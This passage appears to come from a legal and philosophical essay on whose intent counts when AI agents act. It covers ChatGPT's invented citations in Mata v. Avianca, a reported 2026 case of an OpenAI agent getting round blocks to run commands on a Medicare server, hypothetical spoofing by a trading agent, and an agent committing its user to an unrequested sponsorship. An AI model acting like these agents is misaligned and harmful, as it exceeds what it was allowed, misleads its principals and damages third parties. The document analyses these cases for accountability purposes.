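People can also carry out what an AI system suggests. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming he had been injured on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT and cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply. LoDuca had checked its style but read none of the cases.

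In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which their firm was jointly liable. Castel wrote that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but have a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring that what they file is accurate, so using ChatGPT was not in itself the problem.

Schwartz testified that he had thought ChatGPT couldn't invent cases. If so, he did not intend to cite a false one in the original filing. But he also admitted that he had searched for the full text of one decision and couldn't find it. In March, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't locate most of the cases. In April, the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to provide copies, and they submitted excerpts of the invented decisions. They began to admit the truth only in late May. Castel based the finding of bad faith on false statements and "conscious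 avoidance", which is much like wilful blindness. He said the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth earlier.

LoDuca knew less than Schwartz but had not tried to find out more. Legal Dive quotes Castel's distinction between a careless inquiry, which may be merely unreasonable, and signing without any inquiry, which in this case was bad faith.

Yao classifies the case as joint planning in which the AI system controls the "what" and the person controls the "how". That exaggerates ChatGPT's role, since Schwartz had already decided what to argue and was looking for support. The comparison with professional advice still works because a lawyer who relies on someone else's research has to check it. Yao would divide the blame according to what the screen showed. If ChatGPT presented the cases as if retrieved from a database, its developer might share liability. If it labelled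 them as unverified, the lawyers would be mainly at fault. How ChatGPT presented the cases matters for the first filing, but much less after March, because by then the opposing lawyers had given a clear warning.

Treating the two lawyers and ChatGPT as a single agent would have made the case harder to decide. Castel considered each lawyer's conduct separately and based the finding against each on what that lawyer knew and did.

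### Whose movement is it?

Schwartz had weeks to check ChatGPT's output, but a person who steers a movement together with an AI system doesn't have that time. A *brain-computer interface* turns signals from a person's brain into commands for a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm. The signals are often too unreliable for precise movements, so some systems add an AI assistant that works out what the user is trying to do.

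UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test of a brain-computer interface with an AI assistant that interprets what the user intends to do. Four people, one of whom was paralysed, wore a cap that recorded their brain activity and tried to move a cursor to targets and move four blocks with a robotic arm. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the assistant improved the paralysed participant's performance almost fourfold, and that this participant could complete the block task only with its help. Because these results come from one person, they don't show how much the assistant would help others with paralysis.

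They also don't show how much of the success came from the user. Science Media Centre Spain explains that movements are quite predictable once the goal is known, and that the hard part is finding out the user's goal. An assistant can be very good at guessing the goal and still leave the user with little control.

Suppose a woman wants her glass on 95 occasions out of 100 and her phone on the other 5, and her brain signals point to the right object 70% of the time. An assistant that simply followed the signals would choose correctly on 70 occasions. A better guesser would also consider her habits. When the signals point to the phone, there are two possibilities:

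she wants the glass and the signals are wrong: 95 × 0.3 = 28.5 occasions

she wants the phone and the signals are right: 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 occasions

The glass is about eight times as likely as the phone, so the assistant chooses it even then. It is right on 95 occasions instead of 70, but the woman can never get her phone, so she has lost all control over which object the arm picks up. Experimenters could detect this by checking her success with each object separately, or by replacing her signals with random ones to see how often the assistant still succeeds.

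The same comparison helps to decide whose movement it is. If the woman guides the arm most of the way to the glass and the assistant completes the grip, the movement is hers, as long as the arm would have gone to the phone if she had wanted the phone instead. Power steering helps a driver in a similar way.

If the assistant *corrects* the signals, the movement may still be hers, because the signals are only a noisy measurement of what she is trying to do. If she wants the glass and the signals point slightly to one side of it, an assistant that moves the arm to the glass follows her intention better than one that follows the signals exactly.

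If the assistant overrides her and picks up the glass when she wants the phone, she doesn't pick up the glass intentionally, even though her brain activity set the arm moving. But some overrides carry out a decision she made earlier. If she has told the assistant never to lift a hot pan, and it refuses when she reaches for one, it is following a limit she set.

An interface could also act on a movement that the user imagined but did not decide to make. Users control many such systems by imagining hand movements. If a user angrily pictures throwing a cup and a robotic arm throws it, the movement is poor evidence that the user decided to throw it. Deliberate throws raise a different problem for criminal law, because the Model Penal Code defines an act as a "bodily movement". A court that read this literally might find that a user whose own body stayed still had not acted, however clear the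 intent.

### The feeling of having acted

Asking users which movements were theirs won't settle the matter. Psychologists call the experience of being the author of an action the *sense of agency*. *Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines* distinguishes it from the sense of ownership. If somebody lifts your arm, you still feel that the arm is yours, but not that you raised it.

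Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, or use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily than if something made their finger move. The measure is disputed. Marc Buehner, for example, argues that the effect comes from believing one event caused another, rather than from acting intentionally.

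*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Participants still showed intentional binding between their click and a tone that followed it when the help was mild, but the binding fell significantly at medium or high levels of help. Berberian and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in a flight simulator. The more of the task the autopilot handled, the weaker the binding was and the less control people said they felt.

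A device that works badly can make people feel less in control. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), participants moved a robotic hand by imagining movements, and those who had less control over the hand felt less agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* concludes that people usually feel more agency over a robot when it responds and does what they intended. It cites a study in which people steered a walking robot through a brain-computer interface. When they heard footsteps in time with the robot's steps, they steered it faster and felt more in control.

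People can also feel responsible for movements they didn't make. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999), two people moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One was secretly working with the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. If the other participant heard the object's name shortly before the stop, they were more inclined to say they had intended the stop.

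An AI assistant could produce the same illusion by guessing what a user is thinking about and acting just before the user decides. The user's sincere claim, "I did that," would then be weak evidence of control. A driver's claim that the car "just took over" is also weak evidence that the driver lacked control, since heavy assistance can reduce the sense of agency even when the driver's own action started the movement. Recordings of the user's signals and the assistant's corrections would be better evidence in both cases.

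### When nobody holds the whole plan

In larger systems, the people and AI agents may each know only their own part. Suppose a company rents out flats. Omar tells one agent to advertise them as cheaply as possible, and Lena tells another to choose tenants who are likely to pay on time. The advertising agent stops buying space in a district where few people reply. The screening agent gives low scores to people with short credit histories, including many recent immigrants in that district. After a year, hardly anyone from the district has rented a flat. Neither Omar nor Lena wanted this, and neither agent's plan mentions the district.

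On Bratman's account, the people and agents don't jointly intend the exclusion, because none of them plans for the others to contribute to it. List and Pettit's theory allows the company to be an agent, but not everything that results from an agent's conduct is one of its aims. To find out whether the exclusion is an aim, an investigator could change one part of the system and see whether the rest compensates. Suppose Omar restores the advertising and more people from the district apply. If the screening agent then starts rejecting applicants it would previously have accepted, the system is behaving as though it had a target. If the agent screens applicants as before and more people from the district get flats, the exclusion was probably a side effect.

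Compensation of this kind can develop without anyone planning it. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating or being instructed to keep prices high. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

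The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, exchanged messages that let many of them know what the others were trying to do and plan around it. Yao notes that chains of delegation and messages between agents will complicate the evidence in such cases. In the rental company, even complete logs of each agent's work might not reveal the pattern until somebody compared them.

Although there was no shared plan, a director with access to both agents' records could have controlled the outcome by comparing the lettings by district every month and changing the instructions. Omar and Lena each had power over only one of the causes and knew only some of the relevant facts. Omar knew that the adverts no longer reached the district, while Lena knew that the screening agent was rejecting people with short credit histories. Somebody who knew both facts might have foreseen the exclusion. Whether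 the company can legally be treated as having known both, and so as having foreseen the exclusion, is a question of attribution.

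## Whose intent counts in law when an AI agent acts

Omar and Lena each knew one of the two facts that explained why hardly anyone from one district was renting the company's flats. Whether the company knew both depends on legal rules of attribution. These rules differ between contract, crime and claims for compensation, but they all attribute knowledge and intent to a person or a company, because an AI agent has no legal status.

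### Contracts that nobody read

Most US states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under it, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about the deal or reviewed its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The 1999 Act's drafters assumed that electronic agents would stay within their preset instructions, but commented that courts could adapt the Act's definition of them if programs learned to act autonomously.

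Gervais and Nay hold that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. This works well for a hotel whose agent reorders towels every week, but less well for Heyneman, because his decision to use an agent doesn't show that he was willing to buy a sponsorship. The statutes allow software to make a contract, but what he had authorised is a question for ordinary law.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, addressed unexpected actions by automated systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

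Heyneman might meet the first condition, since he had asked only for a speaking slot or some meetings. The second is harder to meet, because people who want to be seen at Davos do buy sponsorships and the businessman had no obvious reason to think this one was a mistake. But if the agent had offered 24 million francs on behalf of a very small company, the businessman should have been suspicious.

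### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. In April 2017, the trading firm B2C2 was buying and selling cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. Quoine had failed to update some of its settings, so its platform stopped receiving prices from other exchanges. The platform then began automatically closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price, and sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

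A contract can be void if one party is mistaken about an important term and the other knows it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that its customers had believed they would trade at close to the market price. Most of the judges reasoned that the programs had no knowledge and were deterministic, meaning that they always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The judges therefore considered the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, from when he wrote it until the trades took place. Boonen had set the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback for when the program had too little market data. He had not expected that somebody would pay it only by mistake, so B2C2 won.

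The judges could ask what Boonen was thinking because he had chosen the number 10. Suppose B2C2 had instead told a language-model agent to trade profitably. One night, while Boonen is asleep, the agent notes in its log that Quoine's price feed seems to have failed, and raises its price to 10 bitcoin. The model's developer has never thought about ether. If only Boonen's and the developer's knowledge counts, nobody knew about the mistake and B2C2 keeps the money. If a human trader had noticed the same thing, a court could have undone the sale. A company could therefore protect itself from the rule on mistake by replacing its traders with agents.

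Determinism is not a useful test, because a developer can remove chance from a trained model and a person still would not have chosen its prices. The reasoning in *Quoine* applies only to the extent that somebody's instructions cover what happened. If Boonen had told the agent to look for exchanges with broken price feeds, his instruction would serve the same purpose as his code did.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, proposed a test that is easier to apply to a trained program. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader, on learning of the trades, would have realised at once that there had been a fundamental mistake. Under this test, a court would not need to establish anyone's state of mind at the time of the sale. But traders would be less sure that their contracts were final, because a court would judge each trade using information that became available later.

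### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get an unwitting person to carry out their crimes. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the poison herself. Lawyers call someone like the nurse or the boy an *innocent agent*.

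The Model Penal Code's version of the rule refers to an "innocent or irresponsible person", and software is not a person. But a prosecutor hardly needs the rule for an AI agent. If a man tells an agent to break into his former wife's email, the agent is his instrument, as a parcel is the instrument of someone who posts a bomb. *Michael* is still a useful comparison because the poison reached the baby by a route the mother hadn't planned. Likewise, the man is no less guilty if his agent passes the job to another agent.

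The rule treats another's act as the defendant's, but it doesn't treat him as having an intent he lacked. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to get a competitor's price list by Friday, "whatever it takes", and the agent hacks the competitor's server. The shopkeeper intended the hack if he hoped for it, but not if he expected the agent to look through public catalogues, however careless his words were.

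If courts ever held that AI agents have their own intentions, it could become harder to convict the people who use them. When another person freely decides to commit a crime, that decision usually breaks the causal link between the crime and whoever set events in motion. A defendant whose AI agent hacked a system could then argue that the agent was no longer innocent and that the hacking was its own choice. As long as the agent has no legal status, courts have good reason to reject this argument.

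### Recklessness in deployment

If nobody intended what an agent did, prosecutors can ask whether somebody was reckless in deploying it. Test results, complaints and earlier incidents can be evidence of what that person knew about the risk.

Recklessness requires fairly specific knowledge of the risk. Suppose the hotel group's purchasing agent orders the wrong pool chemical, and a guest dies. If Nora had read a warning that this agent confuses chemicals, and let it order them unsupervised to save time, a jury could find her reckless and perhaps convict her of manslaughter. If she knew only that AI agents sometimes make mistakes, she knew no more than anyone who uses one, and counting that as recklessness would make nearly every user reckless.

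Prosecutors can rely on recklessness only where it is enough for the offence. It is enough for manslaughter, but offences of unauthorised computer access commonly require more. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, the defendant must intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised.

### The agent that got into a Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how much depends on this requirement. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public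 data from another government body, it found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had run into blocks and found a way round them (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

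Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, it is an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. The prosecution must prove that the defendant:

- caused the access
- intended to cause it
- knew that it was unauthorised

OpenAI arguably caused the access, because it set the agent to work. Data counts as restricted only if an access control system protects it. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that the agent needed no password, though the blocks that Albanese described suggest that such a system existed.

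Intent is the greater difficulty. Under the Code, a person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI wanted information about medical spending, which is a different aim from getting into private files. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the company says it learned of the breach only in August, and what it learned then can't establish its intent in June. The July attack on Hugging Face also can't show what OpenAI knew a month earlier. If a human hacker tried one government body and then broke into another, that would be good evidence of purpose. Here the same conduct is evidence about the agent, which can't be a defendant.

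The prosecution might do better with the Code's rules on companies, which allow it to prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that the board or a senior manager authorised or permitted the offence, or that the company had a *corporate culture* that encouraged or tolerated it. Messages showing that staff noticed agents getting round access blocks and let them continue would be strong evidence. The absence of the usual safeguards isn't enough by itself, since a company can run a less restricted model believing that other measures will contain it.

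In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some specialists publicly argued that it should be. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he gave no direct answer. His government had not released its full review of the incident.

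Nobody had publicly reported a charge by early December, and no court had ruled on the incident. This doesn't show that OpenAI committed no offence, because prosecutors also consider whether a case is worth bringing, and ministers had described the incident's effects as minor. The government and a parliamentary committee have recommended new rules. The committee's recommendations don't themselves change the law (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026).

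### What a company's employees know

Australia's rule on corporate culture is unusual because courts in most legal systems start from a particular human whose state of mind can count as the company's.

English courts have traditionally treated a person's intent or fault as the company's only if that person was very senior, part of its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the cheap packets had run out, because the store's manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his fault to be Tesco's. Parliament has since widened the rule for economic crimes to include senior managers. In American federal courts, by contrast, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job, if the employee acts at least partly for the company's benefit.

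Neither rule helps if no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, so that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court approved this instruction, which states the *collective-knowledge doctrine*. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

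Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge" (1997) that lawyers had read too much into the case. They saw it as a case of wilful blindness, citing evidence that the bank had deliberately avoided learning about its duty. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to apply the doctrine to false claims for government money, because doing so could make a company liable for a "knowing" falsehood when no employee knew that anything was false.

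The criticism is strongest for intent. If one clerk knows the first half of a telephone number and another knows the second half, it makes some sense to say that their office has the number. But one clerk's wish to save money on adverts and another's wish for reliable tenants don't combine into an aim of keeping out people from one district. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, Omar and Lena's company knew both relevant facts, but it doesn't follow that the company had drawn the conclusion, let alone that it intended the exclusion.

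### Does a company know what its software knows?

Part of the reason the flats are empty may be something no employee ever knew. The screening agent's records might show that it was rejecting nearly everyone from the district, even if Lena had never opened them.

Mihailis Diamantis argues in "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020) that a company's algorithms can be part of its mind. He builds on Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto, whose notebook serves as his memory. If a company relies on a program to store information and make decisions as it once relied on employees, he sees no good reason for a court to count only what the employees think. His approach would supply the missing state of mind in the Law Commission's example of the false statements to investors, because the company's system would have registered that the statements were false. It would also prevent a company from reducing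 its liability by replacing staff with software.

The comparison with Otto is imperfect because he wrote the address in the notebook himself and would act on it if he wanted to see the museum. A company's system may contain millions of inferences that nobody has accepted or could find. If all of them count as the company's knowledge, a court could punish the company for something nobody there had a chance to correct. Diamantis's proposal is easier to accept for a system that makes the company's decisions than for one that only stores its data. If the investor system writes the false statements and acts on what it has learned about their effect, the company has at least used that information.

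Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find something out. Each way of establishing a fact gets a score:

score = speed × reliability

speed = 1 / (1 + expected time / reference time)

reliability = (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − verification error)

The three error rates are the chances that the system finds the wrong records, misstates what they contain or wrongly confirms the answer. Multiplying in this way assumes that the errors are independent. The company's score is the score of its best method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes.

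Suppose the rental company has an AI search tool that could compare lettings by district in 2.5 minutes, and the reference time is 10 minutes. The tool's speed is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If its three error rates are 5%, 10% and 5%, its reliability is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, and its score is about 0.65. This is above a threshold of 0.6, so the company would count as knowing about the exclusion. If its only method were a clerk who needed 40 hours to go through paper files, the score would be about 0.004 even with an error rate of 1%, and the company would not count as knowing.

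The difference between the two cases does matter for what the company *ought* to have known. Perrier observes that a board has a weaker claim to ignorance of a fact that a search would have revealed in milliseconds than of one that archivists would have taken months to find. A company that suspected something and avoided a quick search might also be wilfully blind.

But the score measures the ability to find out, and someone who could look up a train time in ten seconds may still not know it. Nobody at the rental company had asked about the district, and having a search tool doesn't mean that anyone will think to ask. The formula also lets speed make up for unreliability. A tool that answers instantly but is wrong 35% of the time also scores 0.65, though few people would say that its owner knows whatever it reports. And a company could lower its score by keeping its records on paper. The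 measure would be more useful as evidence of negligence than as a definition of the knowledge that a serious crime requires.

### The responsibility gap

All these rules assume that a court can find a person or company to answer for what an AI agent did. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

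1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and can control it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts.
3. So its maker and its operator can't fully predict or control what it does.
4. So neither is responsible for some of the harm it causes.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

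Many current agents don't fit the second premise exactly, because their models' weights stay fixed during use. The third premise is still plausible without the second, because nobody who deploys an agent can list everything it might do, and the notes it keeps can change its behavior from one day to the next.

One reply is that the fault lies in deploying the agent. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can predict that it may bite somebody, even if she can't predict whom. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the founder of a security company says that AI agents' autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a password or a tool. This reply rejects the first premise. Responsibility for a harm requires foresight of the *kind* of harm and some power to prevent it, and people can have both without predicting the particular act.

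In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues that blaming developers and operators works only as long as human control is real, even if indirect, and that such blame becomes a formality as systems become more autonomous. One of Brensing's examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Brensing says no human intended, predicted or could have prevented it. The example is weak because a five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, so people had some control over the market. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and American prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

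The Law Commission's thoroughly tested robot that injures an infant is a better example, because there may be no fault in its deployment. The other reply to Matthias, that liability need not depend on fault, covers this case. The law already holds manufacturers liable for defective products and employers liable for negligent staff, even when they are not at fault themselves. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They point out that the law already deals with those who lack intentions, either by ascribing an intention to them or by holding somebody to a standard of reasonable behaviour.

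According to this reply, nobody may be to blame, but the injured person can still be compensated. The same reasoning can't justify punishment, because a court can't fairly convict anyone of a serious crime if every person involved acted reasonably. People often want to see *something* punished even so, as a survey by Lima and colleagues found. A narrow version of Matthias's gap therefore remains in criminal law. Inventing an intent to close it would be a mistake, just as it would be after an accident involving no machine.

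### Autonomy as a defence in California

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 and covers civil claims, rules out autonomy as a standalone defence. A developer defending such a claim therefore can't go directly from the third step of Matthias's argument to the fourth.

The statute doesn't make anybody liable, since the person suing must still prove whatever the claim requires. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others were partly at fault. If a Californian company's agent damaged a stranger's website, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent did it on its own. It could say that it had tested the agent for six months and had no reason to expect the damage, though this defence may rely on much the same facts. The court would therefore consider whether the company should have seen the danger,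 rather than whether the agent acted by itself. The statute doesn't affect criminal cases, in which lack of intent can still lead to an acquittal.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A lawsuit in Florida shows that a claim about an AI system's words can go ahead without anyone deciding what the system intended. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She claimed, among other things, that the app was defectively designed and that its makers were negligent.

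American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, as Gervais and Nay explain, so claimants generally couldn't use the strict liability that applies to products. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as how it checked users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

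The company had also argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Conway was not prepared to accept this at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The dispute is partly about intent. When a novelist writes a cruel character, the character's words express something the novelist meant to say. It is less clear who meant to say what the chatbot told Setzer, since no employee wrote it or read it before he did.

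Garcia's other claims didn't depend on the answer. To win on defective design, she would have had to show that the app was unreasonably dangerous and that this contributed to her son's death, but not that a chatbot or anyone at the company wanted to hurt him. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

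## Proposed legal definitions, tested on the same cases

The main claims in Garcia did not depend on intent, but other legal rules do, and scholars disagree about how to apply those rules when an AI agent acts. Some would have courts treat the agent's conduct as intentional, others would look for fault in the people behind it, and a few would put the agent itself on trial. One case each from contract, criminal and tort law shows how these approaches differ.

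### The test cases

The contract case is the Davos sponsorship. Heyneman's agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, although he had asked only for a speaking slot or some meetings.

For the criminal case, suppose a trading firm tells an AI agent to buy wheat futures (contracts for wheat to be delivered at a later date) as cheaply as it can. The price is $6.00 a bushel. The agent learns that if it offers to sell a very large quantity at slightly above that price, other traders expect the price to fall and lower their own offers. It places such sell offers, buys ten contracts of 5,000 bushels each at $5.99, and cancels the sell offers before anyone accepts them. This saves the firm 10 × 5,000 × $0.01 = $500. Nobody at the firm suggested this or knows about it.

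A human who did the same would be spoofing, which the US Commodity Exchange Act defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The regulator of these markets has said that recklessness isn't enough. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, usually because the price has moved, but a spoofer already plans to cancel an order when placing it. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted of spoofing by an American jury. The programmer who built his software testified that Coscia wanted it to work like a decoy, whereas nobody at the wheat trader's firm asked for anything like that.

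In the tort case, Ruth is paralysed and uses a robotic arm that follows signals from her brain, which an AI assistant corrects. She is pouring tea when her brother reaches across the table. She tries to put the teapot down, but the assistant has learned that she nearly always finishes pouring. It treats the change in her signals as an error and keeps pouring, and the tea scalds her brother's hand.

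| Case | Who intended what | Who had control |
|---|---|---|
| Davos | Heyneman intended to speak or meet people. The agent, if it can intend anything, intended the payment as a means to that. | The agent, over the negotiation. Heyneman and Shortwave, beforehand, over whether it could commit him to pay. |
| Trading | The firm intended to buy cheaply. The agent, if it can intend anything, intended to cancel its offers. | The agent, over each order. The firm, over whether to run the agent and within what limits. |
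| Robotic arm | Ruth intended to put the teapot down. Nobody intended the scald. | The assistant, over the arm at that moment. The maker, over how readily it overrode her. |

### Holding people to objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that a law requiring intent could leave people free to cause harm through software that has no intentions. They propose two rules. Where the law requires an AI program to have an intention, courts should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where liability would normally require a person to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the law should instead require the people who design, maintain and use an AI program to act reasonably. Stricter standards would stay as they are, so a company that replaced its financial advisers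 with software would still owe its clients the same high level of care.

They support this by explaining why the law considers what people were thinking. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that someone accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take his words. Otherwise, people might keep quiet about things they had a right to say. Ayres and Balkin point out that software has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

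But if prosecutors could convict the firm's head of trading of spoofing because she had supervised the agent carelessly, she, not the software, could go to prison. She would lose the protection that *Counterman* gives to human defendants, even though her liberty is equally at stake. Ayres and Balkin work through defamation and copyright, where the usual result is a payment, and their rules suit those fields much better than serious crime.

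The presumption also gives the wrong answer about the agent. An honest trading agent can foresee that it will cancel most of its orders as prices move. If courts presume that it intends whatever it can foresee, they must conclude that it places orders with the intent to cancel them, which makes it a spoofer. English law abandoned a similar presumption for human defendants in 1967.

Ayres and Balkin mention a narrower Senate bill from December 2023, which would have removed the mental element from violations of securities law involving AI, unless the defendant "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. Congress didn't pass it. Removing the mental element would not have been enough for spoofing, because what remains is placing and cancelling orders, which is legal. Legislators would have to describe the conduct differently, for example as running a system that places orders under a written or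 learned rule for cancelling them before anyone can accept them.

The approach is simpler in the Davos case. A principal could not escape a contract by saying he didn't know what his agent was doing, and using software in place of a person would not reduce anyone's obligations. Some users already think this way. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent pay his parking tickets, compares its mistakes to those of human employees in the article The Star carries. But a human assistant told to arrange a speaking slot could not necessarily commit his employer to a sponsorship either, so the question of the agent's authority would remain.

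### Five factors

Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an agent's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. The court would consider five factors:

- *autonomy and initiative*: how far the agent chose its own methods
- *goal persistence*: whether it kept pursuing an aim when it met obstacles
- *inducement of reliance*: whether its design leads people to trust it
- *opacity*: whether anyone can explain what it did
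- *deployment context*: whether it works in a risky field such as finance, or with vulnerable people such as children

The main attraction is that a company could no longer argue that nobody had decided anything because its agent acted autonomously. Gervais and Nay reject the possible objection that this effectively makes the agent a legal person. They argue that a legal person has rights and duties throughout the law, whereas a finding under their factors would apply only to the claim before the court. The finding would give the agent no rights, and a human or a company would still have to pay.

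A more serious problem is that only autonomy and persistence are evidence of an aim. If nobody can explain what an agent did, the company that runs it should perhaps have to explain, but the agent's conduct is no more purposeful for being unexplained. The wheat trader would score high on nearly every factor, but so would an honest trading agent, which also chooses its own methods, pursues profit persistently, works in finance and is hard to explain, so the factors can't separate spoofing from ordinary trading. A court would need evidence about the particular offers, such as whether the agent still makes them when it is guaranteed the wheat at $5.99.

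Treating conduct as intentional can also hurt the person it is supposed to help. A court could call the scald intentional because Ruth's assistant showed initiative, people with paralysis depend on it, and its corrections are hard to explain. If it did, the maker's insurer might refuse to pay, because liability policies commonly exclude injuries that the policyholder intended. Her brother would do better to claim that the arm was defective. Gervais and Nay would probably agree, since they want the classification to vary with the legal purpose.

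On contracts, they hold that a principal who gives an agent a broad mandate bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Their test is whether the mandate would reasonably lead an agent to believe it had authority. Because software may have no beliefs, a court can ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from the same instructions. By that test, an assistant told to get Heyneman a speaking slot would probably have called him before promising $31,000. The businessman could still win if Heyneman had made the agent look authorised.

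Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal law, which they want to be a last resort, aimed at people who knowingly expose others to an unjustified risk. They suggest *endangerment offences*, which punish someone for creating a danger even if no harm follows. An offence of recklessly deploying a trading agent could cover a firm that had seen warning signs of manipulation, but would rightly exclude one that had no warning.

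### Reading human fault from a system's design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use the agent as evidence about the people behind it. They call their framework a "permeable legal fiction". A company's separate legal personality can shield its owners, but this fiction is supposed to let a court look through the AI system at the choices that shaped it. Each part of the system stands in for a part of human fault:

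| Feature of the system | What it is evidence of | Where a court could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The reward or objective that the developers set, and the examples they trained it on |
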